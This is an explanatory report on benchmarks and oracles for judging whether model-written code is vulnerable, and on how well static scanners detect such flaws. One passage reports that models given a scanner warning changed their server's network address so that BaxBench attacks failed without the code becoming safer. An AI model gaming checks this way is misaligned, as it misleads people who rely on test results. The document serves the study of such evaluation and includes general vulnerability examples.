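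The Sakai test has a flaw that shows in queries like the one in `find_items`. Sakai originally used parameterized queries. The team created many of the bugs by replacing these with joined strings, and used the original code as the fixed version. The flawed version therefore calls the Java method `createStatement`, while the fixed version calls `prepareStatement`. A tool could get full marks by flagging `createStatement` and ignoring `prepareStatement`, without checking where any value came from. A harder test would have kept the joined string in both versions and properly filtered the input in the fixed one, as in MITRE's example of a message number converted to an integer. The team recommends this design and considers the high discrimination rates on Sakai inconclusive.

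NIST could compare how tools did on existing and injected bugs only in Wireshark and DSpace, because the test had no existing bugs in SQLite or Sakai. In DSpace, Tool N's discrimination rate was 67% on injected bugs and 11% on existing ones. Someone who tests a filter by planting flaws in model-written code needs the same comparison, and can get it by including some flaws that a model produced on its own and scoring them separately.

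## How the correct answers are established

A tester who plants a flaw in a program already knows it is there, but when a model may have produced one on its own, someone has to determine afterward whether the code is vulnerable. Researchers call the source of the correct answer an oracle. For model-written code, the oracle may be a human reviewer, a test that attacks the running program, or a second language model. For human-written code, it is often the record of which functions developers later had to fix. Many studies treat a scanner's results as the correct answers, but this can't reveal the vulnerabilities the scanner misses.

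Errors in the oracle's labels can make the filter's score inaccurate. If the oracle labels a vulnerable function as secure and the filter flags it, the tester records a false positive, even though the filter was right.

### Human reviewers

In 2026, two research teams had people review Python code that models had written. The reviewers on one team agreed almost perfectly, while those on the other disagreed on a third of the programs.

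Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, used 1,080 programs written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, ten for each of 108 tasks. Each task targets a single CWE entry, so for an SQL injection task the reviewers only had to decide whether the program contained SQL injection. One reviewer labeled all 1,080 programs, and a second independently labeled 108 of them, one from each task. Their agreement was 0.94 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect. They settled disagreements by discussion, or by asking a faculty expert if that failed. They labeled 39% of the 1,080 programs vulnerable.

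Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, asked the much broader question of whether a program contained any kind of vulnerability that someone could exploit in the context of the task. Two software engineers, with seven and eight years of experience, each labeled the same 50 programs, marking a program secure if it had no such vulnerability. They gave the same label to 33 programs, for a kappa of 0.361.

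Kappa corrects for the fact that two reviewers will sometimes agree by luck:

- Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the reviewers agreed no more often than chance would predict. The counts that Lunghi and colleagues report are enough to reconstruct how the two engineers' labels lined up:

| | Second engineer: secure | Second engineer: not secure |
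|---|---|---|
| First engineer: secure | 15 | 15 |
| First engineer: not secure | 2 | 18 |

The two engineers agreed on 33 of the 50 programs, so observed agreement is 66%. The first engineer called 60% of the programs secure and the second called 34% secure. If they had assigned labels at random at those rates, both would have said "secure" for 20.4% of programs (0.60 × 0.34) and "not secure" for 26.4% (0.40 × 0.66), so chance agreement is 46.8%. Kappa is therefore (0.66 − 0.468) / (1 − 0.468), or 0.361.

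By the same formula, Firouzi and Ghafari's 0.94 would mean that the reviewers disagreed on only about three of the 108 programs they both labeled, assuming each called about 39% of them vulnerable. But Firouzi and Ghafari report this figure after describing how the reviewers settled their differences, so it may not reflect the first, independent labels.

The difference in the question probably explains much of the gap. A reviewer who knows the name of the flaw knows where to look and what counts as an instance of it. Without the name, the reviewer has to search for every kind of flaw and then decide how realistic an attack must be to count. The two engineers differed mainly in how strict they were about that last point. In 15 of their 17 disagreements, the first called the program secure and the second didn't. But the programs also differed. Those in the second study came from tasks that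 researchers had chosen because scanners flagged solutions to them, and such code may contain more borderline cases.

Disagreement on this scale greatly affects a filter's score. A filter that reproduced the first engineer's labels exactly would flag 20 programs. Scored against the second engineer's labels, it would have 90% precision (18 of 20) but only 55% recall (18 of 33). A filter that reproduced the second engineer's labels would have 55% precision and 90% recall when scored against the first's. These scores would not show that either filter is bad, since each matches an experienced engineer's labels exactly.

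Firouzi and Ghafari's narrow question avoids most of this, but it leaves many weaknesses unlabeled. "Secure" in their data means only that the program lacks the one weakness its task targets. If a model answered an SQL injection task with a parameterized query but also wrote the database password into the code, the reviewers would label the program secure. A filter that flagged the password would be right, but the labels couldn't confirm it. Both scanners in the study frequently reported weaknesses other than the target, and nobody knows how many of those reports were correct. The labels can therefore support a recall figure for the target weaknesses, but not a precision figure for all of a filter's alerts.

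### Tests that attack the code

Researchers can avoid some of these arguments by running the code and attacking it. CWEval (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which every task has two sets of tests. The functional tests check that the program does its job, and the security tests check whether hostile input causes something harmful to happen. What counts as harmful depends on the weakness. For SQL injection, a test can check whether the program's data is still intact. For inputs that make a program hang, the test sets a time limit. For memory errors in C, the researchers compile the program with a tool that reports illegal memory access as it happens.

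Peng and colleagues judge code by its outcome because the same flaw can take many forms. Their example is a CodeQL rule for functions that check whether a web address belongs to a trusted site. The rule looks for a few specific string operations. It caught two flawed functions, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a sound one. A security test can judge all five by the same standard because it only checks which addresses each function accepts.

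The tests could be wrong, so each CWEval task comes with at least two reference solutions. The secure one must pass every test. The insecure one must pass all the functional tests and fail at least one security test, which confirms that the flaw is real and that ordinary testing would miss it.

SecEvalPlus also tests single functions. It is one half of CodeSecEval, a benchmark that Wang, Cao and colleagues built with eight software engineering students (*Toward Secure Code Generation*, 2024). In one task, the model has to write `find_files`, which lists the files in a directory. The insecure reference solution inserts the directory's name into a shell command, so a second command attached to the name would also run. The security test supplies such a name and requires the function to stop with an error.

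*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) requires a model to write the whole server side of a web application, such as a forum or a calculator. It runs each application in an isolated container and sends it ordinary requests, then attacks. The attacks can expose flaws that ordinary requests miss. In many languages, for example, the shortest way to write a calculator is to pass the user's formula to a function that runs it as code. This gives the right answer for `2+3`, but it also runs any malicious program the user sends instead.

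Security experts wrote BaxBench's attacks. They began with a list of likely attacks for each application, then extended it by studying sample solutions from GPT-4o and human programmers, partly with a commercial scanner. Most attacks use only the application's public interface, so the same attack works whatever language the model wrote in. Others examine what the application leaves behind, for example by searching its database for unencrypted passwords.

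Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, took a different starting point with LSCBench. They began with 150 real vulnerabilities, most of them from public CVE records, and removed the code around each one. A coding agent has to write the missing part again without being told that security matters. The four benchmarks differ considerably in size and scope:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Languages | Kinds of weakness | What the model writes |
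|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | 119 | C, C++, Go, JavaScript, Python | 31 | A short piece of code |
| SecEvalPlus | 140 | Python | 14 | A function |
| BaxBench | 392 | Go, JavaScript, PHP, Python, Ruby, Rust | 13 | A web application's server side |
| LSCBench | 450 | C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python | 24 | Functions, files or a large part of a project |

### Why a failed attack doesn't prove safety

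A successful attack demonstrates that a program is vulnerable. If the attack fails, the program may still be vulnerable to other attacks. Vero and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on security, because the true share of secure programs may be lower than the measured share.

Attacks written by experts can miss many insecure solutions. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) describes an automated system that wrote new attacks for BaxBench's 28 applications. These marked more than twice as many solutions insecure as the experts' attacks had. The researchers checked all 71 of the new security tests by hand and found only one unsound, so most of the additional verdicts are probably correct. In 11 of the applications, the new tests looked for the same vulnerability as the old ones but more thoroughly, for instance by trying more ways to reach it. However, the new tests didn't explicitly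 check for unencrypted passwords, as BaxBench's tests do.

Vulnerabilities that the attacks miss make a filter's precision look worse than it is. Suppose a filter flags 40 programs. The attacks succeed against 20 of them, and another 10 have vulnerabilities that no attack tried to exploit. The filter's measured precision is 50%, but its real precision is 75%. Measured recall is too low if the filter catches a larger share of the vulnerabilities that the attacks missed than of those they found, and too high if it catches a smaller share.

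An attack can also fail because the program doesn't work. As Wu and colleagues point out, a program that does nothing passes every security test. Lunghi and colleagues found with BaxBench that models given a scanner's warning often changed the network address on which their server accepted requests. Neither users nor attackers could then reach the application, so the attacks failed even though the code was no safer. The usual remedy is to count a program as secure only if it also passes the functional tests.

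### When the tests themselves are wrong

Safe code can also fail security tests. In SecEvalPlus, a function has to reject bad input by raising one of the errors that the test's writers chose to accept. Wang and colleagues defend this as a clear and repeatable rule that a program should stop when it can't be sure an input is safe, but a function can be safe without following that rule.

The simplest safe solution to `find_files`, for example, is a single call to `os.listdir`, Python's directory-listing function. It never starts a shell, so an attacker cannot inject a command. Yet it fails the published test, which also supplies an empty directory name and accepts only a `ValueError`, because Python raises a `FileNotFoundError` instead. Wang and colleagues seem to count invalid inputs like this among the security cases. If so, the benchmark would label the function insecure, and a filter that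 correctly passed it would be scored as having missed a vulnerability.

A task in the other half of CodeSecEval asks for a function called `getPickleData` that returns "deserialized data". Pickle is a Python format for storing data, and loading a pickle from an untrusted source can run an attacker's code. The test requires the function to reject pickles and read JSON instead, a format the task never mentions. Refusing untrusted pickles is good practice, but a model that fails this test may have written what the function's name describes.

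Other tests are too lenient because they check the wrong thing. Wu and colleagues had planned to reuse the tests that came with their CVE records, but their security experts found that many of these searched the source code for a keyword or an error message from the official fix, so vulnerable code could pass if a comment contained the right words. In another benchmark, the researchers found a test for improper file deletion that checked for an expected error message but not whether the protected file still existed.

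They rewrote the tests for LSCBench so that each one carries out an attack on the running program. To accept a set of tests, they required the following results:

| | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable version | Pass | Fail |
| Fixed version | Pass | Pass |

The team started with 226 CVE records, and 215 met this standard. As a further check, they pasted the lines of each fix into the vulnerable code as comments. Comments don't change how the program behaves, so the security tests must still fail. A test that passes depends on the program's text instead of its behavior.

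These checks take fairly little effort, and anyone who writes security tests for a filter evaluation could adopt them. They show that a test correctly classifies one known flaw and one known repair, but the test may still give the wrong answer when a model writes a different version, as the `os.listdir` solution shows.

### Labels taken from vulnerability fixes

Writing attacks takes expert time, so benchmarks that rely on them have only a few hundred tasks. Researchers who train models to detect vulnerabilities need far more examples, which they usually get from the history of open-source projects.

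A script finds a commit (a recorded change to the code) that fixed a known vulnerability. For each function that the commit changed, the script labels the old version as vulnerable and the new version as sound. It also labels functions that the commit didn't change as sound. Datasets such as BigVul and DiverseVul could grow so large because nobody has to read the code.

However, developers often change other things in the same commit. Suppose a programmer repairs `find_items` by adding a parameterized query and also tidies up a function that prints the results. The script labels the old versions of both functions vulnerable, although the printing function was never vulnerable. The opposite error is harder to detect. A function counts as sound if nobody has fixed a vulnerability in it, but it may have one that nobody has found yet.

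In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried to clean up this data. They merged several existing datasets into a new one, PrimeVul, removed duplicates, and applied stricter labeling rules. A function counted as vulnerable if it was the only one the commit changed. It also counted if the public description of the vulnerability named the function, or named its file and the commit changed no other function there. The researchers tested models on code newer than the training data.

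In manual checks, only about a quarter of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels were correct, compared with roughly nine in ten under PrimeVul's rules. Detectors scored much lower on PrimeVul. One model with 7 billion parameters had an F1 score of 68% on BigVul and 3% on PrimeVul.

Bad labels were only part of the reason for that drop. PrimeVul also removed duplicate functions that a model could have memorized during training, and its mix of vulnerable and safe code is closer to that of real projects, which makes high precision harder to achieve. I think the safest conclusion is that a detector could score well on BigVul without being much use on code it hadn't seen before. Anyone who reads that a filter performs well on a patch-derived dataset should check which dataset it was and how its builders cleaned it.

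PrimeVul also contains pairs of functions from before and after a fix. The two versions share at least 80% of their code, according to *Learning to Focus* (2025), a vulnerability detection paper that uses the dataset. A tester can therefore use the pairs to check whether a filter distinguishes vulnerable code from the fixed version, as NIST did with its fixed programs.

### Functions without their callers

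Cleaner labels don't help if the labelled code doesn't contain enough information to decide whether it is vulnerable. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) surveyed research on machine learning for vulnerability detection and found that nine in ten papers from the previous five years defined the task as deciding whether a single function contains a security flaw. The researchers argue that in almost all cases nobody can decide this from the function alone.

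Risse and colleagues found that functions labeled vulnerable were often vulnerable only because another part of the program called them in a dangerous way. Many functions labeled safe would have been vulnerable if such a caller had existed. Similarly, `find_items` is vulnerable when a website calls it and harmless when only the nightly script does. These labels therefore describe the whole program, even though the dataset attaches each one to a single function. A detector that predicts these labels correctly from the function alone may be relying on incidental clues, such as the coding style of a project with many reported vulnerabilities.

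This objection to function-level datasets is serious, but testers can work around it. They can label weaknesses instead of vulnerabilities, since building a SQL query by joining strings is a weakness regardless of who calls the function. They can also specify the context in advance, as CWEval's task descriptions do by stating, where it matters, that a value comes from a user. The tester then knows which label is correct, but an output filter that receives only the finished code may not have the information that the label depends on.

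BaxBench avoids the problem more completely. The model writes the entire server side of the application, so the filter can examine the code that receives users' requests. BaxBench sends its attacks as requests to that same code.

### Language models as judges

A language model can label thousands of programs quickly, can read the task along with the code, and doesn't need a working attack. However, measuring how often its labels are right is difficult. RiskyPy, a benchmark of Python tasks, includes one of the more careful attempts.

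For *RiskyPy*, Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) chose 12 areas of programming where security mistakes are common, such as database access and running shell commands. They had a model write a task for each combination of up to three areas, without mentioning security. They kept a task only if a small model could solve it and one of two scanners, Bandit or Semgrep, flagged another model's solution. This left tasks for 101 of the 298 combinations. Lunghi and colleagues used a version with 73 tasks.

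Because scanners had helped choose the tasks, using the same scanners to decide which solutions were secure would have been circular. Lunghi and colleagues instead had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 judge the programs, using the same definition of "secure" that they gave to the two engineers. They then compared the judge's labels with the engineers' on the 50 programs:

| Comparison | Same label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
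| First engineer and second engineer | 33 of 50 (66%) | 0.361 |
| Judge and first engineer | 37 of 50 (74%) | 0.463 |
| Judge and second engineer | 36 of 50 (72%) | 0.467 |
| Judge and both engineers, where the engineers agreed | 28 of 33 (85%) | 0.699 |

Lunghi and colleagues note that the judge's labels matched each engineer's more often than the engineers' labels matched each other. On the 17 programs that the engineers labeled differently, the judge matched one engineer nine times and the other eight times. Lunghi and colleagues conclude that the judge's labels fall within the range of human disagreement.

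That is a fair description, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem. There were only two possible labels, so whenever the engineers disagreed, the judge had to side with one of them. Nobody established the correct answers for those 17 programs, so we can't tell whether the judge was right. Its 85% agreement on the other 33 programs is more informative, because two people independently reached the same verdict on each. The judge differed from them on five, and with so few programs the 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 93%. Those 33 programs were also presumably the easier cases.

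RiskyPy uses the same model to judge whether programs work, and also checks these judgments against those of three reviewers, each with more than six years of Python experience. Of the 30 programs they reviewed, individual reviewers rejected between three and 24. Their average kappa was 0.09, barely better than chance. The model matched the reviewers' majority vote on 26 of 29 programs, with one tie left out. In the other three cases, it rejected code that the majority had accepted despite small departures from the task.

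Chenail-Larcher and colleagues call the judge conservative but consistent. But I would be cautious about using the majority vote as a standard, because when one reviewer accepts nearly everything and another rejects nearly everything, the third casts the deciding vote on most programs. The judge's high score may largely reflect agreement with that one person.

*Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) uses a much smaller judge, a model with about 0.6 billion parameters fine-tuned to recognize vulnerable code. The judge did much better than two scanners on 142 model-written Python programs that people had labeled, and the researchers adopted it to evaluate their own method of generating secure code. This is a reasonable argument for replacing scanners as the oracle, but a judge can outperform them and still mislabel many programs.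 A tester who uses one should have people label a sample of the code under test, and report the judge's errors on vulnerable and sound programs separately. If the judge misses vulnerabilities, the filter's misses go uncounted, and if it labels sound programs vulnerable, the filter's false alarms are counted as catches.

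## How many vulnerabilities scanners catch

Published recall figures for rule-based scanners range from 0% to 94%. The figures depend on the scanner, what the researchers counted as a catch, and how they chose the test code.

### Known vulnerabilities in C programs

Much of the older evidence comes from C, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand and small mistakes are often exploitable. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) tested six scanners on 27 open-source programs with 192 known vulnerabilities. Five were free, including CodeQL, Meta's Infer, and Flawfinder, which mostly looks for calls to risky functions. The sixth was a commercial product that the study did not name.

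The scanners were scored by function rather than by line, because a scanner usually warns where a mistake could do damage, which may be some way from the mistake. In one function from the library Libxml2, a length calculation on line 3 can overflow. No scanner flagged line 3, but three correctly warned about later lines that use the result.

Even with the function as the unit, a catch can mean several things. Lipp and colleagues tried four definitions:

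| What counts as a catch | Missed by the best scanner | Missed by the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Any warning in at least one affected function | 47% | 30% |
| A warning of the right class in at least one affected function | 70% | 57% |
| Any warning in every affected function | 64% | 43% |
| A warning of the right class in every affected function | 80% | 69% |

The commercial product was the best single scanner under all four definitions. Under the most lenient definition, it found 45 more vulnerabilities than the best free scanner. CodeQL's score was lower because it produced no results for one group of programs, Binutils, after running for more than two weeks, and the researchers counted all 59 vulnerabilities there as missed. That understates how well CodeQL's rules work, but it is the right score from the point of view of a user, who would get no results from an unfinished scan.

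Lipp and colleagues couldn't calculate precision, because the programs may contain vulnerabilities that nobody has reported. Instead, they measured the share of all functions that each scanner flagged. Their comparisons imply that the commercial product flagged roughly 15% of functions, while it flagged at least one affected function for 53% of the vulnerabilities. Its warnings therefore pointed toward the vulnerable parts of the code. Some of this association may only reflect function length, since a long function has more room for a vulnerability and for an unrelated warning.

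### Warnings that have nothing to do with the vulnerability

A filter that checks pull requests examines a change to a program, and that change may contain only part of a vulnerability. *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2024) tested five free scanners on 815 commits from 92 C and C++ projects. Each commit had contributed to a vulnerability that was later reported.

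Flawfinder warned about at least one vulnerable function in 52% of the commits, and CodeQL did so in 46%. When the warning also had to match the vulnerability's broad CWE category, Flawfinder's figure fell to 38% and CodeQL's to 11%.

The researchers then read a sample of 400 warnings from the vulnerable functions. Only 7% identified the vulnerability, and 76% had nothing to do with it. In the other 17%, either the line or the message was relevant, but not both. A warning in the right function is therefore weak evidence that the scanner found the vulnerability. Since these are percentages of warnings, they don't show how many commits had at least one useful warning.

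In *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools*, Hassler, Görz and Lipp (2025) measured how much this matters for recall. They ran five free scanners on 112 known bugs from the Magma collection, which also supplied more than half of the vulnerabilities in the 2022 study. The scanners produced over 44,000 warnings. The researchers first matched these to the bugs automatically, counting a bug as found if a scanner reported the right kind of weakness, or a closely related one, in the right function. By this measure, CodeQL found 31 bugs, or 28%.

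Two of the researchers then read all 424 warnings in the functions that contained the bugs and judged whether a code reviewer could identify the bug from each warning. On this stricter test, CodeQL found eight bugs, or 7%. All five scanners together found 12, compared with 40 by automatic matching. The 2022 study also matched warnings automatically, so its recall figures are probably too high.

Scanners score much higher on synthetic code. Esposito, Falaschi and Falessi (2024), in *An Extensive Comparison of Static Application Security Testing Tools*, tested eight of them on the Java part of the Juliet suite. The most accurate had 100% precision and 58% applicable recall, which counts only the kinds of weakness it detected at all. The researchers conclude that missed vulnerabilities are a bigger problem for scanners than false alarms. The point about misses fits the results on real software,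 but the precision figure is generous. If a scanner warned about a sound function but named a different weakness from the one under test, the researchers counted a correct pass, even though a developer would have received an alert.

### Vulnerable code and its repaired version

The largest recent test compares vulnerable code with the same code after repair. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) reports results for three releases each of CodeQL and Infer, and one version of Semgrep, on 10,000 vulnerable and 10,000 fixed versions of C and C++ code from 1,116 projects. A scanner counted as flagging a case if it gave at least one relevant warning anywhere in the files the security fix changed.

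| Scanner | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2021 release | 7.1% | 7.5% | 48.5% |
| CodeQL, 2024 release | 13.1% | 13.0% | 50.0% |
| CodeQL, 2026 release | 20.7% | 21.3% | 49.2% |
| Infer, 2021 release | 3.6% | 3.7% | 48.7% |
| Infer, 2024 release | 10.2% | 5.1% | 66.5% |
| Infer, 2026 release | 8.5% | 8.9% | 48.8% |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% | 49.2% |

CodeQL's recall almost tripled between 2021 and 2026, but its false positive rate rose just as fast. The 2026 release flagged 1,356 more vulnerable cases than the 2021 release, and also 1,376 more cases in which the vulnerability had been fixed.

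The precision figures show the same thing. Half the cases in this test are vulnerable, so precision equals r / (r + f), where r is recall and f is the false positive rate. That is 50% only when the scanner flags vulnerable and fixed code equally often. A precision of 49% is therefore about what random flagging would give.

The problem is more obvious when vulnerabilities are rare. If r and f are equal, precision always equals prevalence. If 2% of code is vulnerable, 2% of the flagged code is too, so a developer learns nothing from the flag.

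In one case, CodeQL's 2024 release flagged both the vulnerable and the fixed versions of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers. The 2023 vulnerability involved an empty Content-Length header, the part of a web request that states its size, and the repair made HAProxy reject such headers. Both warnings were about a line that checks for overflow, which the repair didn't change. Tang and colleagues therefore had to record one true positive and one false positive, although neither warning concerned the vulnerability.

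They also examined the projects in which a scanner's score had fallen most sharply from one year's code to another's. Only 6 of the 39 CodeQL warnings and 2 of the 620 Infer warnings in these cases touched a line that the repair had changed. These proportions may not be typical because the researchers chose extreme cases, but they fit what Hassler and colleagues found by reading warnings.

This is a hard test for a scanner, because the two versions of the code are nearly identical. A scanner could fail it and still help separate careless code from careful code, as the 2022 results on C functions suggest. Some of the fixed versions probably contain other vulnerabilities, so some of the warnings counted as false positives were probably correct. But a filter that sends code back for repair has to detect when the repair has worked, and most of these scanners showed no sign that they could.

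The 2024 release of Infer was the exception. It flagged vulnerable code twice as often as fixed code, but still missed 90% of the vulnerable cases. The 2026 release did not show this difference.

Tang and colleagues warn against reading the table as showing the effect of upgrading a scanner, because the releases came with different rules and the researchers also ran them differently. They compiled each program for the 2021 release of CodeQL but used the later releases to analyze the code without a normal build.

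### Python programs written by GPT-4o

There are far fewer measurements on code that models have written. Firouzi and Ghafari ran CodeQL and Semgrep on their 1,080 Python programs, 39% of which their reviewers had labeled vulnerable. The false positive rates below follow from their recall and precision figures:

| Flagged by | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% | 11% |
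| Semgrep | 54% | 52% | 32% |
| Both | 30% | 76% | 6% |

CodeQL missed two thirds of the vulnerable programs, and Semgrep missed almost half. But unlike in the test on repaired C code, both scanners were more precise than random flagging, which would have had a precision of 39%. CodeQL flagged vulnerable programs about three times as often as secure ones.

The test was easier, which probably explains much of the difference. The vulnerable and sound programs weren't near-identical pairs. They were also short, and each task targeted a well-known kind of weakness, which toolmakers are most likely to have written rules for. But GPT-4o had criticized and revised each program before the scanners ran, which may have removed some of the more obvious flaws.

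One of the remaining flaws was in a program that was supposed to redirect users only to pages on example.com. The program checked the address against a text pattern, but an address such as `https://example.com@evil.com` may pass, even though a browser treats everything before the @ sign as a user name and goes to evil.com. Neither scanner flagged the program. Because the code contains a check, a scanner would have to detect that the check is inadequate to flag it.

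The study also shows why comparing totals isn't enough. Semgrep passed nearly half of the vulnerable programs and flagged about a third of the secure ones. The two kinds of error happened to cancel out, so it passed 60% of all the programs, close to the 61% that the reviewers labeled secure.

Firouzi and Ghafari report in their abstract that 61% of CodeQL's results and 65% of Semgrep's matched the reviewers' labels. Those percentages don't follow from the paper's own recall and precision figures, which imply about 68% for CodeQL and 63% for Semgrep. The implied percentages make CodeQL look more accurate than Semgrep, which reverses the abstract's ranking.

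### One model, three benchmarks

Lunghi and colleagues tested Semgrep and another scanner, Bandit, on Python programs from three models. They counted a program as flagged if either scanner raised an alert, and included only programs that worked. They took the correct answers from each benchmark's own oracle: security tests for SecEvalPlus, attacks on the running program for BaxBench, and a model judge for RiskyPy. The results for one of the models, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, were as follows:

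| Benchmark | Working programs | Insecure | Flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 347 | 62% | 3% | 4% | 75% |
| BaxBench | 166 | 41% | 34% | 32% | 39% |
| RiskyPy | 211 | 45% | 90% | 94% | 48% |

The model and the scanners are the same in every row, yet recall ranges from 4% to 94%. Recall varied similarly on code from the other two models, both from the Qwen2.5 family. It was 5% to 6% on SecEvalPlus and about 80% on RiskyPy. On BaxBench it was 42% for the larger model. The smaller one produced only 12 working programs, too few to judge.

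The high recall on RiskyPy is expected, because its tasks were chosen from those on which Bandit or Semgrep had flagged another model's solution. The scanners flagged 90 of the 96 insecure programs, but also 99 of the 115 secure ones. A filter that blocked every program would have had slightly higher recall and nearly the same precision.

The scanners flagged very little on SecEvalPlus, catching 9 of DeepSeek's 215 insecure programs. Lunghi and colleagues explain that many of this benchmark's weaknesses have no pattern in the code for a rule to match. For example, when a check is missing, there is no suspicious line to flag.

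SecEvalPlus also has strict tests, which can fail a safe function for raising the wrong type of error, so some of the 206 misses may not be real vulnerabilities. But even if half of the 215 programs were safe, and all nine that the scanners caught were insecure, recall would rise to only about 8%.

BaxBench is the most realistic of the three benchmarks, since its programs are complete web applications and its attacks show that a flaw is exploitable. The percentages that Lunghi and colleagues report for DeepSeek correspond to these counts:

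| | Exploited | Not exploited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 22 | 35 | 57 |
| Not flagged | 46 | 63 | 109 |
| Total | 68 | 98 | 166 |

The attacks succeeded against 22 of the 57 flagged programs (39%) and 46 of the 109 unflagged ones (42%), so a flag gave developers no additional reason to worry about a program. If the scanners had flagged 57 programs at random, about 23 would have been exploitable (57 × 68 / 166), one more than the 22 exploitable programs they actually flagged.

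The scanners flagged 32% of the exploitable programs, but they also flagged 36% of the programs that withstood the attacks, so the 32% recall is a misleading measure of how well they detect vulnerabilities.

Much of this comes from a single Semgrep rule, which warns when a server accepts connections on all of its network addresses. That setting can expose a program its developer meant to keep private, but BaxBench requires it so that its tests can reach the application. The most common alert was therefore about something the model had been told to do, and had little to do with whether the attacks would work.

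Lunghi and colleagues chose BaxBench partly because of this conflict, so the result is closer to a worst case than an average. The 166 programs come from three runs through the same 84 tasks, which makes them weaker evidence than 166 separate tasks would be. The flags were slightly informative for the larger Qwen model, where the attacks succeeded against 68% of flagged programs, compared with 61% of all working ones.

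Even so, the conflict could easily arise with a deployed filter. Whether a setting is dangerous often depends on what the user asked for, and a scanner that receives only the code can't take that into account.

### Fragments and code that doesn't compile

Most of the tests used whole programs, but an output filter may receive only a function or a few lines. As with `find_items`, the fragment may leave out the place where untrusted data enters or the code that would make it safe. It may also lack the import statements that show which library a call belongs to, so a rule written for one database library may not match `db.execute`. Some scanners can't run on a fragment at all. Infer, for example, analyzes a C program by following its compilation, and an isolated function usually won't compile.

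*Can LLM Prompting Serve as a Proxy for Static Analysis* (Ceka, Valecha and colleagues, 2024) tested CodeQL, Semgrep, SonarQube and Amazon's CodeGuru on single functions from real projects, each in a vulnerable and a fixed version. People had written the functions, but the scanners received them much as a filter receives a model's answer. Each scanner used the rules that could run on partial code, and had to report both the right location and the right kind of weakness.

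They report the following results for the scanners:

| Kind of weakness | Vulnerable functions | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 95 | 6.3% |
| Null pointer dereference | 70 | 1.4% |
| Integer overflow | 38 | 0% |
| Use after free | 57 | 0% |

The 6.3% result for command injection represents six of 95 functions. The discrimination rate was 0%, so the scanner that found them must also have flagged the fixed versions of all six. The null pointer result, including its 100% precision, comes from a single correct warning.

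Ceka and colleagues attribute the low recall to the partial code. That is plausible, particularly for use after free, where a program uses memory it has already released, often in a different function. But they didn't run the same scanners on the complete projects, so their study can't show how much the missing code lowered recall. When Hassler and colleagues read the warnings for complete C programs, CodeQL's recall was 7%. A strict definition of a catch may explain the low figures as much as the missing code does.

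Code can also be complete but broken. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) describes an attempt to scan C and C++ programs from ten models with CodeQL, Snyk Code and CodeShield. Some of the expected files contained no code. Others had syntax errors or used unsupported libraries, which made the CodeQL analysis harder.

A scanner may report success even when it hasn't analyzed all the code. In the study by Tang and colleagues, every Semgrep run ended with a success message, but in 79% of cases the log recorded a parsing problem or a timeout. In many of these cases, Semgrep may have skipped only a small part of the code. Still, a filter that treats "no warnings" as "safe" will pass code that the scanner never analyzed. Anyone testing a filter should count these cases separately, because better rules won't fix them.

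### What a second scanner adds

Since different scanners have different rules, a natural way to raise recall is to run several and flag the code if any of them raises an alert. Four of the studies show how much this helps. The combined figure for the Python programs is calculated from the rates for CodeQL, Semgrep and both together:

| Study | What counts as a catch | Best single scanner | Combined |
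|---|---|---|---|
| Lipp and colleagues | Any warning in an affected function | 53% | 70% |
| Charoenwet and colleagues | Any warning in a vulnerable function | 52% | 78% |
| Hassler and colleagues | A warning that identifies the bug | 7% | 11% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | A flag on a vulnerable program | 54% | 58% |

The two largest gains come from studies that counted any warning in the vulnerable function as a detection. Some of that gain is due to chance, because scanners that flag more functions will also flag more of the vulnerable ones. In the study by Lipp and colleagues, the best combination flagged an extra 15% of all functions. Picking that many more functions at random would have raised recall by roughly 8 percentage points, about half of the 17 observed.

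The extra warnings also take a lot of work to check. That 15% amounts to about 8,300 functions, and the combination found 34 more vulnerabilities than the commercial scanner alone. A reviewer would have had to read more than 240 extra functions for each additional vulnerability.

Scanners can also be slow. In the study by Charoenwet and colleagues, Flawfinder took an average of 20 seconds per commit, CodeQL almost six minutes and the slowest scanner 45 minutes. Running all five in sequence would have taken about an hour, which might be acceptable for a pull request but not for a user waiting for a model's answer.

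On the model-written Python programs, adding CodeQL to Semgrep raised recall by only 4 points and raised the false positive rate from 32% to about 37%. Recall rose so little because Semgrep had already flagged most of the vulnerable programs that CodeQL caught. CodeQL was more useful for confirming Semgrep's reports. Flagging only the programs that both scanners reported raised precision to 76% but reduced recall to 30%.

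The choice of scanners may matter more than the number. *PurpCode* (2025) compared CodeQL with CodeGuru on model-written code and manually checked the weaknesses that each reported most often. CodeGuru missed fewer of these, while CodeQL raised false alarms for the ones it reported most. This was a small case study in a paper about training safer models, so it doesn't settle which scanner is better. But a team that picked one without testing it on its own model's code could easily pick the wrong one.

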